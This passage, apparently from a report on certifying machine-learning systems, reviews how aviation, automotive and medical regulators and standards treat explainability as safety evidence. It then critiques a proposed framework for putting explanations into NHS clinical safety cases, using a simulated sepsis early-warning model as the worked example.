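Until the rules are final, an applicant is more likely to encounter EASA's concept paper on machine learning. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and states that it is not definitive or detailed guidance. But EASA can refer to the paper in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how the rules apply to one certification project. An assessor can then require that applicant to follow a recommendation from the paper.

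According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), the agency distinguishes three groups who need explanations: developers, end users, and the people responsible for governance and maintenance after operation. Issue 02 covers the first and third groups in its chapter on AI assurance, and end users in its chapter on human factors.

The division makes sense because the groups need different evidence. One of the use cases in Issue 02 is a visual landing guidance system. If a network finds the runway in a camera image, its engineers need to know whether it relies on the runway's markings or on a road beside the runway, which they can investigate by editing images. The pilot needs to know whether the guidance is usable in the last minutes of the flight, and only a trial with pilots can show whether the display makes this clear. After an incident, investigators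 need a record of what the system received and what it did. An applicant who offers all three groups the same heat map will probably not give any of them the evidence they need.

EASA (2026) summarises its current position in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur. It says that users, organisations and authorities should have the information they need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and that the level of explanation should fit "the safety and operational context". This is mainly knowledge about the system, and a developer can provide much of it without examining the network's internals. EASA also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how they have dealt with explanations and whether the role they expect a person to play when something goes wrong is realistic.

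In the same paper, EASA states another principle for AI-based tools in general that bears on explanation software. If people independently verify everything a tool produces, the tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose. If they rely on its output in a safety-related activity without such checks, it should be qualified in proportion to the risk. Engineers who use a heat map to choose their next tests may therefore not need to qualify the mapping software, since the tests will show whether their suspicion was right. But if they cite the map as their only evidence that a detector ignores the stripes, by this principle they would first have to show that the software works.

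EASA (2026) has also proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. When nobody is present to read an explanation during the operation, engineers and investigators have to learn more from the explanations they receive.

Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard on how to develop and certify learned components. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many aviation standards, are drafting it as ARP6983 and ED-324. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) lists it as in development, with a target of December 2026, so an assessor cannot yet require an applicant to conform to it.

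### Road vehicles and the general standard on explanation

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety for carmakers. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO publishes before there is agreement on a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car industry's work on malfunctions and functional insufficiencies to AI, and calls for an argument, with evidence, that the AI in a vehicle is safe enough. Before it was published, Abrecht and colleagues listed it among the standards inspired by the idea of safety concerns.

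A carmaker that bases its safety argument on those concerns has to show how it has dealt with each of them, including incomprehensibility and brittleness. Its engineers and assessors are the ones who need to understand the model, before release and again after each significant change to it. Explanations are one kind of evidence they can use, along with wider testing, a second type of sensor, and restricting the car to roads that the tests represented well.

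UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is centred on the safety case and calls for independent assessment of it. It grades the points the case should address, from mandatory to recommended, and leaves the choice of technology to the developer. An assessor working to either document can ask why a detector's test results should hold on new roads. If the developer answers with an explanation of the detector, the assessor can then ask for evidence that the explanation is correct.

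ISO/IEC (2025) published a technical specification, TS 6254, on methods for explaining machine learning models and other AI systems. It describes approaches that "can be used" to meet the objectives of different stakeholders, but does not require developers to adopt any particular one. According to a summary of the specification, its intended readers include regulators and auditors, and it also covers the role of explainability in verifying and validating a system. A developer could cite TS 6254 to show that a method is recognised, but not to show that the method explained a particular detector correctly.

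### Medical devices

In June 2024, the medical device regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain (the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA) jointly issued guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The principles, which are recommendations, define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device to the people who need it, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic.

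Because of those last words, the manufacturer of an opaque model can follow the principles by stating what the device is for, how well it performs and on which patients it does worse, even if nobody can explain how it reaches a diagnosis. The intended audience includes clinicians, patients and hospital administrators, who should receive the information when they need it, such as before a purchase, during use or after an update. The regulators recommend designing it around these readers, so an assessor has a reason to ask whether any of them have tried using the information.

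The same regulators had published broader principles for machine learning in 2021. One concerns how the person and the AI perform as a team, and another concerns giving users clear information. None of these principles specifies where an explanation belongs in a hospital's safety documents.

### A proposal for NHS safety cases

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a conceptual framework for England's health service. Its sole author is a nurse and independent researcher, and nobody has tested the framework in a working NHS service.

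Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, require a safety case for health software. They also require a hazard log, which lists each identified hazard with its controls and the evidence for them. Clinical safety officers are responsible for this work. The standards date from 2013 and do not define what evidence about a model's reasoning these documents should contain. Gigiu leaves the standards and their documents unchanged, and proposes five checkpoints at which explanations would go into them:

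| Checkpoint | Explanation evidence | Document that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard identification | Which inputs the whole model depends on, and signs of bias | Hazard log |
| 2. Validation and verification | Explanations of single predictions, compared with clinical expectations | Clinical risk management file |
| 3. Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' review of whether they can understand and use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
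| 4. Risk control and safety justification | A summary that links the findings to the safety argument and the remaining risks | Clinical safety case |
| 5. Surveillance after release | Changes in the explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

The paper illustrates the scheme with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis, which uses vital signs and laboratory results to estimate a patient's risk. SHAP scores, combined over many patients, show that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to breathing rate and lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during sepsis. The safety officer logs the new hazard that the model may miss patients whose sepsis looks unusual. The log also includes an analysis of the failure, its clinical impact and possible remedies.

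The developers then add data and retrain the model. New SHAP scores show a better balance, and LIME explanations of individual predictions agree with what doctors expect from physiology. These results go in the clinical safety case, although the general scheme has them go in the risk management file. Clinicians also review contrasting cases on a dashboard. After release, periodic audits check whether the importance of each input has drifted.

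The first step is a good use of explanation because it turns a vague worry about a black box into a specific hazard, with an owner and a place in a document that people already maintain. The evidence that the developers have dealt with that hazard, which is missed patients, is much weaker. A model can spread its weight more evenly and still miss just as many patients, and the example gives no count of them before or after retraining.

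An assessor would want an entry more like the following example, whose figures are invented. Among 200 sepsis patients with a normal white cell count, the old model missed 80 and the new one missed 50, while false alarms among other patients did not increase. The SHAP scores would have suggested which group to check, but the safety claim would rest on the numbers of missed cases and false alarms.

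Giving lactate more weight could even be misleading. Staff often order a lactate test because they already suspect sepsis, but an early-warning system is most useful before anyone does. A model that relied on the result might partly reflect their suspicion, much as the ventilator model may have followed the settings its doctors chose.

Drift in the explanations needs similar care, because average importance depends on the patients as well as the model. Take a model that adds up its inputs and gives each year of age a weight of 0.02, with age 60 as the baseline. A patient's SHAP score for age is then

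φ = 0.02 × (age − 60)

On a ward with patients aged 50 and 70, the scores are −0.2 and 0.2, so their average size is 0.2. On a ward with patients aged 40 and 80, the average size is 0.4. The audit would show that age had become twice as important, even though the model had not changed. Conversely, a faulty new laboratory machine might cause errors without changing the average scores much. Still, the audit can run before anyone knows which patients had sepsis, so it could give an early reason to investigate.

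Gigiu recognises that explanations can be unstable or incomplete, and treats them as "corroborative rather than conclusive", alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. The paper also calls them core safety evidence. These descriptions are compatible if safety documents routinely include explanations but no claim rests on them alone.

Some of the paper's practical advice would help under any standard. Developers should store each explanation with the exact version of the model and data that produced it, because retraining can make it obsolete. Clinicians should get a simple version, safety officers a detailed audit trail, and developers the technical diagnostics. Anyone who copies the paper's references to the AI Act should check them first. It cites Articles 61 and 62 for surveillance after release, following the draft's numbering, but these duties are in Articles 72 and 73 of the adopted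 Act.

Gigiu next plans a prototype model to fill in the documents with real results. The paper also suggests pilots in the AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing ways to regulate medical AI. It recommends starting with lower-risk tools, such as those that help with clinical notes.
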